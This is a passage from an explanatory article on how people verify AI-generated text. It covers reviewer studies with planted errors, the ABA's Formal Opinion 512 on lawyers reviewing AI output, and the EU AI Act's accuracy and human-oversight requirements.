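These people were checking research claims and obscure facts. Confirming that a court case exists takes seconds, and a doctor can check a note against their memory of the visit. But fully checking a long technical report can easily take longer than writing it would have, which explains why people skip it.

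Even a careful check can fail. DeepFact's specialists missed at least 33 of 120 planted errors. If a reviewer did no better than that on flagged claims, about two and a half of the six false claims in the example report would remain. The reviewer would probably do somewhat better with good evidence attached to each flag, as DeepFact's specialists did.

In the MedFabric study, three people with biomedical training tried to identify the false version in each of 120 pairs of answers, using a retrieved extract. Their majority verdict was correct 53.3% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. MedFabric describes them as expert clinicians in its abstract but acknowledges in its limitations that licensed clinicians would make the test stronger, so the result is weak evidence about practicing doctors. It is better evidence that the extracts were inadequate for checking, because reviewers who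 later settled the disputed cases using the full source documents confirmed most of the planted errors. A reviewer should therefore have the whole source open, not only the lines the software selected.

### The duty to check

Professional rules generally make the person who uses a text responsible for it. In the United States, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand the limits of the tools they use and review AI output before filing it so that they don't mislead a court. Supervising lawyers must make sure their staff do the same. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. Courts have fined and suspended lawyers who failed to check AI output.

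Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarize many contracts. If the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, reading every contract may be unnecessary.

Testing a sample of outputs and trusting the rest is reasonable for low-risk work, but a measured error rate doesn't show whether a particular unchecked text is correct. If a lawyer tests 30 summaries and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be almost 10%. The lawyer therefore has to read the contract itself to check any clause that could decide a purchase.

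Under the opinion, a lawyer who bills by the hour can charge clients for time spent reviewing AI output, but not for the hours the AI saved.

The European Union's AI Act also puts duties on the companies that build AI systems. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout their use, but the Act sets no minimum figure. The developer must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how that was measured. High-risk systems include many medical devices and systems that help judges research and interpret the law. A general chatbot that a lawyer uses to draft a brief is not normally classed as high-risk.

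The Act originally set these duties to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses it lists, such as in courts, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, respectively. Organizations that use a high-risk system must also assign competent people to oversee it, and the developer must design it so that those people can stay alert to **automation bias**, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.
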